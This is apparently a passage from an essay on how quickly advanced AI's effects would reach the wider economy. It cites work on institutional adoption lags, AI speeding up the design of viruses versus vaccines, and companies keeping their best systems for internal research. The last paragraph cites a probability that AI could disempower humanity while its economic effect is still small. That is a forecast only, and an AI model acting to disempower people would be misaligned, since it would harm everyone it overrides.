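Even if takeoff is short in the laboratory, change elsewhere may be slower. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the timing of the effects will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

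Davidson reached a similar conclusion about ordinary business from very different premises. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, and that employers would take about ten years to adopt it across nearly the whole economy. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers and firms resist being replaced, and people would want to be careful about handing over important decisions. Very capable AI might help companies overcome some of these obstacles.

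Institutions slow change less where a few people can act without them. Chan and colleagues give the example of biological weapons. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

AI companies might also keep their best systems out of the economy for a while. If AI researchers are worth more to a company than the customers it could serve with the same chips, it will use the chips for research first and sell the results later. Partly for this reason, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became capable of disempowering humanity.
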